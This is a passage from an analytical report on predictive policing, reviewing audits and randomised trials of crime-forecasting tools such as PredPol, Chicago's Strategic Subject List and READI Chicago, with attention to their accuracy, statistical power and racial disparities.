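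Grogger, Jordan and Kirchmaier developed methods to adjust for this effect. They found that even after the adjustment, officers predicted poorly, and in some cases did worse than if the same number of high-risk ratings had been assigned at random.

The officers' errors were consistent with several known habits of judgement. One is representativeness bias, which means judging a case by how closely it resembles a typical dangerous one and neglecting how rare dangerous cases are. Officers also seemed to overreact to some information and to consider only part of what they had. Using information that the questionnaire did not cover improved the predictions of more skilled officers but worsened those of less skilled officers.

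These findings cast doubt on a common safeguard, having officers review the model's output. The West Midlands team, for example, assured its committee that officers would do this and use their own judgement. If officers differ this much in skill, some reviews will correct the model's errors and others will add new ones. A force should therefore test the officers' final decisions as well as the model's scores.

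Poor predictions by officers do not show that a model would do better. A model of repeat domestic abuse would learn from records that omit the many incidents victims do not report. Its test would also need to adjust for police action. Otherwise, the model could learn that the cases officers took most seriously were safe, when the police had made them safer. The Chicago results do not apply here either, because few other outcomes are recorded as reliably as gunshot wounds.

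## Audits of forecasting systems that police have used

The Most Serious Violence model never guided officers. Police used other systems for years, and journalists, inspectors and campaigners later examined those systems' forecasts and the records they could obtain. These audits have an advantage over most tests on past data because they cover forecasts that police forces received. But missing or contradictory records limited what nearly all the audits could establish.

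### The Geolitica audit in Plainfield

In 2018, police in Plainfield, New Jersey, had a contract for software from PredPol, a company later renamed Geolitica. For its 2023 audit, The Markup compared 23,760 predictions for the city, made between 25 February and 18 December 2018, with the crimes police recorded. Each prediction named a type of crime, a box about 500 feet on a side and one of four police shifts of just under 12 hours. The Markup counted a prediction as correct if police recorded that type of crime in that box during that shift. It enlarged the boxes to 600 feet on a side to allow for imprecise addresses.

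They also left out boxes that officers had visited during the shift, because those visits might have prevented crimes. Identifying these boxes requires records of officers' visits, which the company calls "dosage", and Plainfield was the only one of 38 jurisdictions to supply enough of them. Officers had visited just 129 of the boxes during the relevant shift. City officials said even those visits were coincidences, because the department rarely if ever used the software to direct patrols. The Plainfield data therefore can't show what happens when police follow the forecasts, but they are good for measuring accuracy because the forecasts had not changed where officers went.

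Of the 139 robberies and aggravated assaults that police recorded, 20 matched a prediction. Some boxes overlapped, so those 20 crimes matched 32 of the 5,722 predictions, a success rate of 0.6%. For burglary, the software made 10,141 predictions, and 8 of the 116 recorded burglaries matched one. The Markup puts the success rate of the burglary predictions at 0.1%. Across all the offences the software predicted, which also included car theft and gun crime, 34 of 336 recorded crimes matched a prediction.

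### Better than chance but rarely right

The Markup concluded that the software did slightly better than "blindly throwing darts at a map", but did not calculate how well random guesses would have done. Its published figures allow a rough estimate. If Plainfield covers about six square miles, or 167 million square feet, a box 600 feet on a side takes up 1/465 of it. The audit covered 297 days, or 594 periods of 12 hours, and each prediction applied to one period. One prediction therefore covered 1/465 × 1/594 of the city's area and time, or about one part in 276,000.

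Together, the 5,722 predictions of robbery and assault covered 2.1% (5,722/276,000) of the city over the ten months. If the 139 robberies and assaults had been spread evenly across the city and that period, about three would have fallen in the predicted boxes by chance.

| | Robbery and aggravated assault | Burglary |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 5,722 | 10,141 |
| Share of the city's area and time covered | 2.1% | 3.7% |
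| Recorded crimes | 139 | 116 |
| Matches expected by chance | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| Crimes that matched | 20 | 8 |
| Ratio of actual to expected | 6.9 | 1.9 |

The last row shows a version of the prediction accuracy index that counts hours as well as area. The burglary column includes 37 boxes that officers visited, too few to affect the result.

The ratios are proportional to the area assumed for the city, so a figure of 5.5 square miles would lower the first ratio to 6.4. The calculation has to use the enlarged boxes because The Markup found its matches in them. Using 500-foot boxes would raise the ratios to 10 and 2.7, which would overstate the software's accuracy. The table counts area twice where boxes overlapped, so the boxes covered less than 2.1% of the city's area and time, and the true ratio for robbery and assault is above seven. It would be about 11 if boxes overlapped everywhere as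 much as they did around the 20 matched crimes.

The robbery and assault forecasts were therefore much better than random guessing. The burglary forecasts may not have been, because if 4.3 matches are expected by chance, eight or more will occur about 7% of the time.

Beating an even spread is also easy, because robberies are rare on quiet cul-de-sacs and don't happen in the middle of reservoirs. The four systems in Reading scored between 11 and 23 on a similar measure, although they covered a different mix of offences and flagged less of the town. The Markup did not test a list of Plainfield's past hot spots, so its audit cannot show whether the software did better than such a list. Ana Lalley, the police chief in Elgin, Illinois, which had also used the product, wrote in a 2019 thesis that many officers thought they could make similar predictions from their own experience.

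A forecast can be right far more often than chance and still nearly always be wrong, because a given type of crime rarely happens in any one box during one shift. A randomly placed box would contain a recorded robbery or assault in about one shift in 2,000, compared with about one shift in 180 for the software's boxes. The software also issued 41 predictions for every robbery or assault, so even if one prediction had matched each of the 139 crimes, only 2.4% would have been correct.

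The success rate would still be low if unreported crimes were counted. The Markup cites a national survey in which 41% of victims of violence reported it to the police. If Plainfield's victims reported crimes at the same rate, and unreported crimes fell in the boxes as often as reported ones, the success rate would rise from 0.6% to about 1.4%.

These figures mean that a patrol would have had few crimes to interrupt or deter. Recorded visits to the boxes lasted about 20 minutes on average, or one thirty-sixth of a shift. An officer visiting at a random time would be present for a robbery or assault about once in 6,400 visits. Deterrence is a more realistic aim, but even if every visit had prevented all crime in the box for the rest of the shift, police would have needed about 290 visits, or 95 hours of patrol, to prevent one robbery or assault. Preventing one burglary would have taken about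 1,270 visits, or 420 hours. Overlapping boxes would have reduced these totals somewhat, and a department that visited only the highest-ranked boxes might have done better.

The audit is a much weaker test of the forecasts as a guide to services. A council that fits window locks needs to know which streets will have burglaries over the next year, not which shift they will happen in, but the Plainfield audit counted a burglary on the right street at the wrong time as a miss. Burglary times are also uncertain, as the Reading test found. However, a service could not have used every place the software named, because it flagged about 360 locations over the ten months, which would cover roughly half the city if none of the boxes overlapped.

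### Who lived in the boxes in 38 jurisdictions

Gizmodo found the Plainfield predictions on an unsecured server, in a set of 7.8 million predictions for 70 jurisdictions. For their 2021 study, The Markup and Gizmodo kept the 38 American police agencies with at least six months of data and removed predictions dated outside the periods when those agencies said they had used the software.

The reporters placed each prediction in a census block group, an area that usually has between 600 and 3,000 residents. In each jurisdiction, they compared the 5% of block groups that had the most predictions, and the 5% that had the fewest, to the jurisdiction as a whole. The table shows the number of jurisdictions where each population group made up a larger share of residents in those block groups than in the jurisdiction overall.

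| Residents | Larger share where predictions were most frequent | Larger share where predictions were least frequent |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 25 of 38 | 6 of 38 |
| Latino | 21 of 38 | 7 of 38 |
| White | 8 of 38 | 28 of 38 |

In 27 jurisdictions, low-income households were also over-represented in the areas with the most predictions. The pattern was common but not strong everywhere. Across all block groups, the median correlation (on a scale from −1 to 1) between the number of predictions and the share of residents who were Black was 0.16. It was 0.14 for Latino residents and −0.26 for White residents.

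Block groups are much larger than prediction boxes, so comparing block groups could hide or exaggerate a disparity. The reporters looked inside 135 block groups whose populations had changed little since the 2010 census. In 66% of them, the block with the most predictions had a higher share of Black or Latino residents than the median block. Ten jurisdictions did not follow the general trend. In Farmers Branch, Texas, many boxes fell on shopping-centre car parks and sports fields in wealthier White neighbourhoods. The study still counted those predictions as targeting nearby residents.

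The company told The Markup that the data were "erroneous" and "incomplete". It said that Jacksonville, Texas, had set up too many shifts and so received duplicate predictions, and that the files for at least 20 departments included reports generated for internal tests after the departments stopped using the product. The reporters had already removed predictions outside the confirmed dates, but they kept Jacksonville's because police there had received them. To explain the disparities, the company pointed to differences in reported crime and said that the software had no demographic data.

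The disparity alone doesn't show whether that answer is right. If one area gets four times as many predictions as another, the forecasts exaggerate its relative risk only when it has less than four times as much crime. The Markup said in 2021 that it could not check the predictions' accuracy because it lacked records of how police had responded to them.

The number of predictions is also a poor measure of the risk the software estimated. The software flags the squares at the top of a ranking, so small differences in estimated risk can produce large differences in the number of flags. Suppose the cut-off is 0.030 burglaries a day. A square that stays at 0.031 gets a prediction every day of the year, and one that stays at 0.029 gets none, although their estimated risks differ by less than 7%. The 19-fold gap that The Markup found between two areas of Elgin could therefore reflect a much smaller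 difference in estimated crime. That would not justify the gap, because if officers follow the predictions, residents of the first square bear the whole burden of patrols for a small difference in risk, even when the model is perfectly accurate.

In all 11 departments that supplied detailed arrest data, the block groups with the most predictions had more arrests per resident than the jurisdiction as a whole. More crime or more policing in those block groups could explain the difference. The reporters also found that arrest rates in predicted areas were the same whether or not the software had predicted a crime that day. If the forecasts had led officers to discover more offences there, as in the feedback models, arrests should have been higher on days with a prediction. The result suggests that any such effect was small, or that officers were ignoring the forecasts.

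Replies from the police make the second explanation plausible. Thirteen of the 38 agencies responded, and 11 of those had stopped using the software. The police chief of Piscataway, New Jersey, called it "a useless tool". Police in West Springfield, Massachusetts, said they did not need to pay to learn that a local shopping plaza had a shoplifting problem. A sergeant in Decatur, Georgia, said the department liked the product and used it alongside officers' own knowledge. Only the Elgin department expressed concern about the racial and economic disparities.

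### Contradictory patrol records in Los Angeles

Inspectors with official access to police systems can obtain the visit records that most departments refused to give reporters. *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019), by the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General, used these records to examine PredPol, which the department applied to car theft and theft from cars, and Operation LASER, a programme against gun violence. LASER combined a list of "chronic offenders" with zones that analysts drew around clusters of past gun crime.

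The police recorded the time officers spent in PredPol's boxes in two ways. Officers logged in and out of each box, and a satellite system tracked their cars. In the Devonshire area, the logs showed 3,877 hours for 2018 and the tracking showed 901. In the Harbor area, the logs showed 9 hours and the tracking showed 373. Across the city, logged time in the boxes rose by 41% in a year while vehicle crime fell by 3%. The inspector general declined to draw a conclusion about effectiveness because the figures were so inconsistent. Better records alone would not have shown whether PredPol reduced vehicle crime, since many other things affect it.

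The tracking data show that police cars made 24,247 visits to 1,359 boxes in January 2019. About 74% of the visits lasted less than a minute, and more than half lasted 30 seconds or less, so most were probably cars driving past. The two boxes where officers spent the most time each contained a police building. In most boxes, visits this brief can hardly have changed the crime records much, so a strong feedback loop is unlikely there. A few boxes received long or very frequent visits, and the inspector general could not tell whether the forecasts had caused those visits.

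Police cars spent 138,498 hours in the LASER zones in 2018, but 51% of those hours came from vehicles that were out of service and parked. Three zones contained police facilities, and cars parked there may have accounted for up to a third of the total hours. Violent crime fell by 5% inside the zones and by 4% outside them. The zones did better than their surroundings in seven of the 13 areas compared, and the same or worse in the other six.

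The list of chronic offenders was supposed to follow a points formula. People received five points each for gang membership, being on parole or probation, a past handgun arrest and a violent crime on their record. They received one more point for each "quality police contact" in the past two years. Being stopped could therefore raise a person's score, which could lead to more stops. Staff told the inspector general that only contacts involving a gun counted, which would have limited this effect.

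Police often did not follow the formula. Five of the eight stations inspectors visited chose people through informal referrals from officers, and two did not use points at all. Of the 637 people in the database, 112 had no points. Among the 255 with a detailed score, 44% had one or no arrests for violent crime. Even a rigorous test of the formula on past data would therefore have revealed little about the risk of the people actually on the list.

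The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General could not measure the programme's effect on the people on its list. The database did not record when people joined or left the list, so inspectors could not compare their lives before and after. For about half of the recorded arrests, stops and other events, inspectors could not tell whether the programme had prompted them. They found that the list's racial make-up roughly matched that of people arrested for violent crime. But police decide whom to arrest, so this does not show that the list's make-up matched that of people who commit violent crime.

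In April 2019 police chief Michel Moore planned several changes in response, the Associated Press (2019) reported. The department also said it would stop collecting information on the people it considered most likely to offend, according to Courthouse News' *LAPD Says It Will Dump Data-Driven Policing Tools*.

### Out-of-date scores in Chicago

Chicago's police used a statistical model to compile their list of people at risk, and had $3.8 million in federal grants to develop it. Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built five versions of the Strategic Subject List and then a replacement, the Crime and Victimization Risk Model. Each estimated the chance that a person would shoot someone or be shot within 18 months. The police shut the programme down on 1 November 2019. Two months later, the Chicago Office of Inspector General published its *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police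 Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020).

The advisory calls the scores unreliable, meaning that police lacked an adequate basis for using them. It did not test their statistical accuracy. The clearest failure was that nobody updated the scores between August 2016 and January 2019. The 18-month forecasts had expired by February 2018, but officers could still see them almost a year later. People first arrested after August 2016 had no score during that time, and others kept scores based on old arrests even if they had stayed out of trouble since.

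The model scored everyone police had arrested in the previous four years, 399,412 people by July 2018. It left out victims who had never been arrested, because Chicago's police gave identifying numbers only to people they had arrested. A gunshot victim with no arrests therefore had no score, even though someone arrested for a non-violent misdemeanour could have one. This omission is serious for a programme that offers help, and it was at least partly avoidable, since Heller and colleagues later used a matching program to link victims' records and score some people who had no arrests.

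Police directives allowed officers to use the scores to refer people to social services, select repeat offenders for tougher prosecution and plan operations against gangs. But a single score covered both the risk of shooting someone and the risk of being shot, which call for different responses. The model also counted arrests that had not led to a conviction. If officers visited and warned someone because of a score, that person could face harsher charges after a later arrest.

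Some users misunderstood the scores. One district commander estimated that about 95% of people with a score were gang members or associates, but in the department's own data, 16.3% were confirmed members. All sworn officers could look up the scores, and the department also shared them with the county sheriff and prosecutors. Nobody monitored how any of them used the scores, so the Chicago Office of Inspector General's advisory describes the permitted uses but not how often a score led to a referral, a visit or a charge.

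The model's accuracy also remained largely unknown. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, evaluated version 1, including what happened to the people on the list. When it published the results, the police announced they were already using version 5. Neither the department nor RAND evaluated versions 2 to 5. Frequent revision may have improved the model, but it also kept officers always using a version that nobody outside the project had tested.

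### Amnesty's report on British police

Amnesty International UK covered far more police forces in *Automated Racism*, a 120-page report that Computer Weekly dates to 20 February 2025. Amnesty argues that forecasting tools reproduce racial profiling and calls for a ban. Its evidence is strongest on which systems police have used and what data went into them. Essex Police's model of knife crime and violence drew on information about people's criminal associates, mental health and drug use. The Metropolitan Police's Violence Harm Assessment could profile people whom officers had only suspected of a crime. These are reasons to object to the tools even if their forecasts are accurate, and Amnesty's legal case doesn't depend on accuracy either.

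The report's stop and search figures show that police stopped Black people at higher rates than White people, but not how much the forecasting tools contributed. In the West Midlands in 2024, police stopped 10.3 of every 1,000 Black people and 2.3 of every 1,000 White people, a ratio of 4.5. Amnesty's wider figures for the year to March 2023 are 24.5 and 5.9, a ratio of 4.2. In the London borough of Southwark, where forecasts guided some policing from September 2020, the ratio was 3.3. The disparity in these two areas was therefore close to the general one. The tools may still have contributed to it, because so many forces used them that the wider figures don't show what the disparity would be without forecasts. A better test would compare stops on flagged streets before and after police began using the forecasts, and would also compare them with stops on similar streets that the tools did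 not flag.

Amnesty gives one measure of error, stating that a West Midlands system for predicting knife crime and serious violence was wrong eight times out of ten. A success rate of 20% would be about 35 times the rate for robbery and assault predictions in Plainfield, but the two figures are not comparable without knowing the size of the areas and the length of the forecast period. A system that was right 20% of the time would be ten times better than picking areas at random if 2% of areas had a knife crime in a typical period, but no better than random if 20% did.

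Even an accurate forecast for a street does not show whether a particular person there is carrying a knife, so it would be a poor reason to search anyone.

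## Field trials of acting on forecasts

The audits in Los Angeles and Chicago could not establish whether acting on the forecasts had reduced crime. Better accuracy figures would not have settled the question, because a forecast estimates what will happen to a place or person if nothing changes. A police force or charity needs to know how much its patrols or services would change the outcome, and the people at highest risk are not always the ones it can help most.

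Heller and colleagues express this in the notation economists use to evaluate programmes. Let Y(0) be a man's risk of being shot without a new programme and Y(1) his risk with it. Their Chicago model predicts Y(0), but the treatment effect is Y(1) − Y(0). Suppose, with invented figures, that a job programme has 100 places for men from either of two groups. Men in the first group have a 20% risk, which the programme lowers to 18% because a job does little to end the feuds they are caught up in. Men in the second have a 12% risk, which it lowers to 6%. Ranking by risk gives the places to the first group and prevents two shootings, whereas giving them to the second would prevent six.

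Risk still matters because it limits how much a programme can achieve. Among 100 men with a 1% risk, even a perfect programme can prevent only about one shooting. Heller and colleagues note that the people at highest risk gain the most from some programmes but not from others.

Researchers cannot observe the same street on the same night both with and without a patrol, so they assign patrols or programme places by lottery and compare average outcomes. What they can learn depends on the comparison group. If some flagged streets get patrols and others get none, the trial tests whether patrols work on flagged streets. To test whether software chooses better streets than an analyst does, researchers have to send similar patrols to the streets each one chose.

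### Software against analysts in Los Angeles

Mohler and colleagues compared software with analysts in three divisions of the Los Angeles police. Every day the software and an analyst each marked squares on a map, and officers got one of the two maps, chosen by a random number generator, for the next 24 hours. The maps looked alike, and neither officers nor commanders knew there were two kinds. Across the three divisions, officers had the software's map for a total of 249 days and an analyst's for 261.

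In Kent, England, the study measured only accuracy, and officers never saw the maps. Over 58 days in two Kent divisions, the software's squares captured 99 of 1,191 crimes. An analyst who spent three to four hours a day on the task captured 65.

In the best-known result, from Los Angeles, each extra 1,000 minutes of patrol in the squares chosen by the software was associated with about one fewer burglary, car theft or theft from a vehicle in the division. At average patrol levels, that is 4.3 fewer crimes a week, or 7.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 14%. The estimate for squares chosen by analysts was about half as large and not statistically significant.

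These figures do not show that the software prevented more crime than the analysts did. The gap between the two estimates is 0.5 crimes per 1,000 minutes, with a standard error of about 0.7. Brantingham and colleagues, who include two of the original researchers, later acknowledged that the estimates are too imprecise to distinguish the software's effect from the analysts'.

The 7.4% estimate has a more serious weakness, because the lottery decided which map officers used but not how long they spent in the squares. Officers went there when they had time between calls. A burglary produces a call, so days with more crime could leave less time for patrols even if patrols deterred nobody. The estimate is also suspiciously large. On days when Southwest division's officers had the analyst's map, the software's squares contained only 4.7% of the division's crime, so stopping every crime in those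 squares would not have cut the total by 7.4%. Patrols can also deter crime in nearby streets, but that effect would have to be very large to explain the difference.

The lottery allows a cleaner estimate of how patrols affected crime inside the squares. In Southwest, the software's squares had 46 crimes over the 117 days when officers did not have its map and 38 over the 117 days when they did. That is 17% fewer, but a difference of eight crimes could easily be due to chance.

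The crime totals published with the accuracy results also allow a rough comparison of whole divisions.

| Division | Crimes per day, software's map | Crimes per day, analyst's map |
|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 5.58 | 5.60 |
| North Hollywood | 8.73 | 8.93 |
| Southwest | 8.38 | 8.43 |

Overall, crime was about 1% lower on days when police used the software's forecasts than on days when they used the analysts', but chance could shift that figure by about six percentage points either way. The software may still have had a real advantage. If it cut crime by four percentage points more than the analysts did, as the published estimates suggest, the trial would have needed about five times as many days to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

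Five of the seven researchers disclosed ties to PredPol. Mohler and Brantingham co-founded the company, and three others sat on its board of advisers. The other two worked for the police forces in the study. The researchers projected that the software would save Los Angeles $17.3 million a year compared with no patrols in the squares, a figure that depends entirely on the estimate of 4.3 crimes a week. Their interests do not undermine the lottery, but they make independent trials more important.

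### Too little crime in Shreveport and Philadelphia

Independent researchers had trouble finding enough crime to measure the effect of acting on forecasts. *Was the pope to blame?* (Taylor and Ratcliffe, 2020) describes a 2014 trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, that RAND evaluated. Property crime fell in the districts that used forecasts, but not by a statistically significant amount. The trial was short and covered few districts, and RAND calculated that it could detect a fall in crime only if the fall was at least 30%. The result is weak evidence in either direction.

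*The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) randomly assigned 20 police districts to four groups of five. In three groups, HunchLab's software picked three 500-foot squares in each district every shift. Officers in the first group heard about the squares at roll call and went there when they could. The second group had a marked police car dedicated to the squares, and the third had an unmarked car. The fourth group policed as usual without the software. The experiment targeted property crime for three months, then randomly reassigned the districts and targeted violent crime for another three months.

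Only the marked cars showed a sizeable benefit. Ratcliffe and colleagues estimated that the cars cut property crime by 31% during the patrols and by 40% in the eight hours afterwards. Telling officers about the squares at roll call had no meaningful effect, which is discouraging for departments that buy forecasts without setting aside officers to act on them. Some results suggested more violent crime, but the counts were extremely low.

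There was little crime to prevent in Taylor and Ratcliffe's trial. The three squares had at least one property crime on 3.3% of days in the control districts, compared with 1.3% in the districts with marked cars. Over about 90 days, that is 15 days with a crime against six for each group of five districts. The rate was 60% lower with marked cars, but the difference was not statistically significant.

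They then calculated the trial's statistical power, which is the chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%. The table gives the power to detect a 60% drop, both for the experiment as it was run and for several hypothetical versions, each with one change. The longer version removes the interruption caused by a papal visit.

| Design | Power |
|---|---|
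| As run | 14% |
| Six months instead of three | 14% |
| Marked cars in 15 districts instead of five | 24% |
| 23 districts in each group instead of five | 32% |
| Patrol areas five times as large | 36% |
| Patrol areas ten times as large | 63% |
| Patrol areas 15 times as large | 85% |

Doubling the trial's length would have made almost no difference. Even with more than four times as many districts, the trial would have missed a 60% drop in crime about two times in three. Areas 15 times as large would solve the statistical problem, but only if patrols still cut crime by 60%, which one car is unlikely to do in an area about 1,900 feet across. Taylor and Ratcliffe point out that larger areas would also put more residents under extra patrol.

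Taylor and Ratcliffe also report that weekly property crime across the marked-car districts fell below its expected range during the trial. They call this analysis exploratory. The fall began before the patrols did, possibly because of how they smoothed the data. Nine fewer days with a crime in the squares could also hardly have changed the totals for five districts. The original report had concluded that the reductions were probably too small to affect crime across a district.

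No district in the Philadelphia trial sent a dedicated car to squares chosen from a simple list of past crimes, so the trial provides no evidence that HunchLab chose better places than an analyst would have. It does provide modest evidence for visible patrols in high-crime places.

### Lasting and temporary hot spots in Pittsburgh

Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill (2020), in *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime*, had more crimes to analyze because their trial lasted a year and covered all of Pittsburgh. They divided each of the city's six police zones in half and gave the police forecasts for only one half of each zone every week. A lottery decided which half went first, and the halves then alternated. The researchers also made forecasts for the halves without patrols but kept them from the police, so they could compare hot spots with and without patrols that had been chosen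 in the same way.

At any time, the police had 36 hot spots covering 0.5% of the city. Half were chronic hot spots, which the researchers chose by counting serious violent crimes in each 500-foot square over the past 12 months. On past data, this simple count had picked the most dangerous squares more accurately than nine other methods. The other half were temporary hot spots, where a neural network predicted that violence would rise above its usual level. Officers patrolled each hot spot for an average of about 36 minutes a day.

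| | Violent crimes without the forecast patrols | Violent crimes with them | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic hot spots | 80 | 61 | −24% |
| Temporary hot spots | 15 | 10 | −33% |
| All hot spots | 95 | 71 | −25% |

The counts in the table follow from the differences and percentages that Fitzpatrick and colleagues report. The researchers describe the overall reduction as statistically significant, based on a regression that relates crime to the number of patrols each hot spot received. The lottery did not set that number, but they found no sign that officers had favoured more or less violent places. A simpler check is less conclusive. If the patrols had no effect and crimes occurred independently, a gap of 24 or more would arise about 6% of the time, and a gap of five or more in the temporary hot spots alone would arise about 40% of the time.

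The trial found no evidence that violence moved to the adjacent squares, where crime was 8.6% lower when the hot spots had patrols. Only foot patrols, not car patrols, were associated with less violence. But officers chose whether to walk or drive, so the places and shifts with foot patrols may have differed in other ways.

The table also shows the difference between risk and treatment effect. The temporary hot spots had the larger percentage reduction, but the chronic ones had so much more violence that equal patrol time there prevented almost four times as many crimes. A police force that wants to prevent as much violence as possible could therefore get most of the benefit from a 12-month count. The neural network's advantage was that its hot spots covered 9% of the city over the year, compared with 1.8% for the chronic ones, so it spread patrols to residential areas that the count would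 have left out.

### Squares that dropped off the list

In *Algorithmic Policing* (2023), the economist Jabri studied PredPol in a large American city by using a change to the software rather than running an experiment. On 20 November 2019, the police added home and commercial burglary to the crimes the software forecast. Officers then received a new list of squares each day, but the software kept computing the old list in the background. Jabri could therefore compare squares on the old list before the change, when officers saw them, with squares on the old list afterwards, when officers saw only those also on the new list.

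Putting a square on the officers' list reduced serious crime there by an estimated 2.9 incidents per 1,000 squares per shift, from an average of about nine. That is a reduction of nearly a third, but the 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to about 60%. With 24 squares on each district's list, the estimated reduction amounts to one crime prevented per district every 14 shifts. Crime did not appear to move to the surrounding squares.

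The city had no records of where its patrol cars went, so Jabri measured the effect of listing a square, not of patrolling it. The comparison depends on statistical adjustments for past crime and trends over time, because the old list came first in every district. Jabri also compared squares just above and below the cut-off for the list. This method gave a larger reduction, of five crimes per 1,000, but Jabri did not have the scores behind the cut-off and had to estimate them with a neural network. The published margin of error does not account for errors in those estimates.

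### Patrols that change what people report

In the same city, calls about gunfire rose by about 0.6 per 1,000 squares per shift when a square was on the officers' list, a large increase compared with the average of about 0.5. Patrols seem unlikely to have caused more shooting. Jabri suggests that residents may be more willing to report shots when police are nearby, or that officers hear the shots and call them in.

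PredPol's forecasts in the city used calls about gunfire as well as serious crimes. Patrols could therefore have kept a square on the list by generating more of these calls, and moved it off by preventing robberies and burglaries. The simulations of feedback loops left out the effect of prevention. Jabri's results are rare evidence of both effects in a real city.

A change in reporting can also hide the benefit of a programme. Suppose a street has 100 assaults a year and victims report 40% of them. If officers get to know the residents, assaults might fall to 80 and the reporting rate rise to 50%. The police would still record 40 assaults, so a trial based on their records would find no effect. Assigning streets by lottery does not solve this problem, because reporting changes only on the streets that get the programme. David Weisburd and colleagues raised it in a reanalysis of an experiment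 in Brooklyn Park, Minnesota, where police tried to build ties with residents of high-crime streets.

The problem is probably smaller in the Los Angeles comparison, because officers patrolled squares on both kinds of day and residents could not tell which map the officers were using. The problem is more serious in trials that compare extra patrols with none, especially if the patrols are meant to win residents' trust.

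### Arrests in Los Angeles

Brantingham and colleagues re-examined the Los Angeles trial to see whether the software had led to biased arrests. They compared the racial make-up of people arrested on days when officers used the software's map with that on days when they used an analyst's map. They found no significant difference in any of the three divisions, either across the whole division or inside the marked squares. The table gives their figures for Southwest, the division with the most arrests of Black people.

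| Southwest division | Analyst's map | Software's map |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests in the whole division | 2,840 | 2,702 |
| Share of those arrested who were Black | 66% | 67% |
| Arrests in the marked squares | 102 | 208 |
| Share of those arrested who were Black | 70% | 76% |

Equal shares do not show that either map was unbiased. Suppose two groups commit the same number of offences, but wherever officers patrol, they are twice as likely to arrest an offender from one group. That group will make up two thirds of arrests on both kinds of day, so the comparison will find no difference. The software and the analysts worked from the same department's crime records, so any bias in the records could have affected both maps. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that their study cannot show whether the arrests were biased. The study also did not cover stops and searches that ended without an arrest.

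The numbers for the squares are also too small to rule out a meaningful difference. In Southwest, the data are consistent with anything from a fall of 4 percentage points to a rise of 17 in the Black share of arrests.

In all three divisions, police made many more arrests in the software's squares than in the analysts', nearly twice as many or more. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to higher crime in the software's squares. Arrests per recorded crime were similar in two divisions and lower in the third. Their explanation is reasonable, but residents still bear the burden of the extra arrests. In Southwest's marked squares, police arrested 158 Black people on the software's days and 71 on the analyst's. They arrested six White people under each method. Arrests in the division as a whole did not rise, so the software seems to have changed where police made arrests more than how many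 they made.

### Arrests on and off the PredPol list

Officers in Los Angeles had a map of marked squares on every day of the trial, so the arrest study could not compare arrests in a square with and without special attention. Jabri's data allow that comparison. When a square was on the officers' list, arrests of White people for serious violence in and around it fell by about two thirds. The estimate for Black people was a rise of about a quarter, which was not statistically significant. The difference between the two changes was statistically significant (p = 0.019).

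Black people also made up a disproportionate share of the additional arrests in traffic incidents, where officers have more discretion (p = 0.047). For property crime, Jabri found no evidence that the effect differed by race. After a standard correction for making four Black–White comparisons, none of the differences would be significant at the usual 5% level. The results are a good reason to monitor arrests on flagged streets, but they are not firm proof that PredPol widened the racial gap.

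The two studies' findings are compatible. Sending officers to marked squares could widen the gap in arrests by the same amount whether software or an analyst chose the squares. Jabri would then find a disparity, but Brantingham and colleagues would not.

What officers do in the squares probably matters as much as who chooses the squares. Pittsburgh told its officers to talk to residents and avoid zero-tolerance enforcement. They made four arrests during, or in the half hour after, more than 24,000 patrols of the forecast hot spots. Two were for minor drug offences and two followed emergency calls about domestic disturbances. However, Fitzpatrick and colleagues counted only arrests, and say other studies would have to examine how the patrols affected relations with residents.

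### The Strategic Subject List pilot

Jessica Saunders, Priscillia Hunt and John Hollywood evaluated the 2013 pilot of Chicago's Strategic Subject List in *Predictions put into practice* (2016). The list named 426 people whom a model rated at highest risk of gun violence, and police commanders were supposed to take preventive action. People on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed than similar people who were not on it, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting.

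The researchers suggest that some officers may have used the list to look for suspects in shootings that had already happened. If so, arrests would have risen because police were looking at people on the list, not because those people were committing more shootings. Chicago had not chosen the names at random, so unmeasured differences between the two groups could also have contributed. The pilot is still an example of a forecast without a settled intervention, because officers knew who was supposed to be in danger but had no clear way to protect them.

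### Jobs and therapy in Chicago

READI Chicago offered men 18 months of paid, supported work together with group cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change habits of thought. Earlier studies suggested that therapy could help people slow down and think in a crisis, and that a job might strengthen the effect. According to the University of Chicago Crime Lab (2023), nobody yet knew whether the combination reduced shootings.

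*Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence* (Bhatt, Heller and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of READI Chicago with 2,456 men from five of the city's most violent neighbourhoods. An algorithm picked some of the men from police records, outreach workers recommended others, and staff found the rest among people leaving prison or jail. A lottery then decided who was offered a place in the programme. Men in the control group could still use any other available services. Some of the researchers had helped develop the algorithm.

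The referrals reached men in great danger. The control group had 11 shooting or homicide victimisations per 100 men over 20 months. In the first version of the study, Bhatt and colleagues put that rate at 54 times the average for Chicago. Because the rate was so high, they could look for an effect with a few thousand participants, whereas the Philadelphia experiment had only 15 days with a crime in its control squares. Of the men who received an offer, 55% attended at least once.

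After 20 months, READI had produced no statistically significant change in the trial's main outcome, an index of serious violence that the researchers had chosen before the trial. The index gave equal weight to being shot or killed, arrests for shootings and homicides, and arrests for other serious violence.

The result was more promising for one part of the index, arrests for shootings and homicides, which fell by an estimated 65% among men who took part. That fall was not statistically significant after a correction for testing three measures (p = 0.13). The paper's first version put the fall at 64%, which meant only 2.1 fewer arrests per 100 participants, or about 1.2 per 100 men who received an offer. It also estimated 18% fewer victimisations and 13% more arrests for other serious violence, but neither estimate was precise enough to show a real change.

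Bhatt and colleagues also weighted each crime by its cost to society. By this measure, READI saved between $182,000 and $916,000 per participant, at least four times what it cost, and the saving was statistically significant (p = 0.03). This result differs from the main one because shootings cost far more than other crimes and so dominate the total. The estimate comes from a secondary analysis and depends heavily on a small number of very costly events, but a city could reasonably find it persuasive because the programme's purpose was to prevent shootings.

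### Algorithm and outreach referrals

The results were much better for the men outreach workers had recommended. Among those who took part, arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 79% and victimisations by 43%. Both changes remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The researchers had planned this comparison in advance, which makes it more credible than one found by searching through the data.

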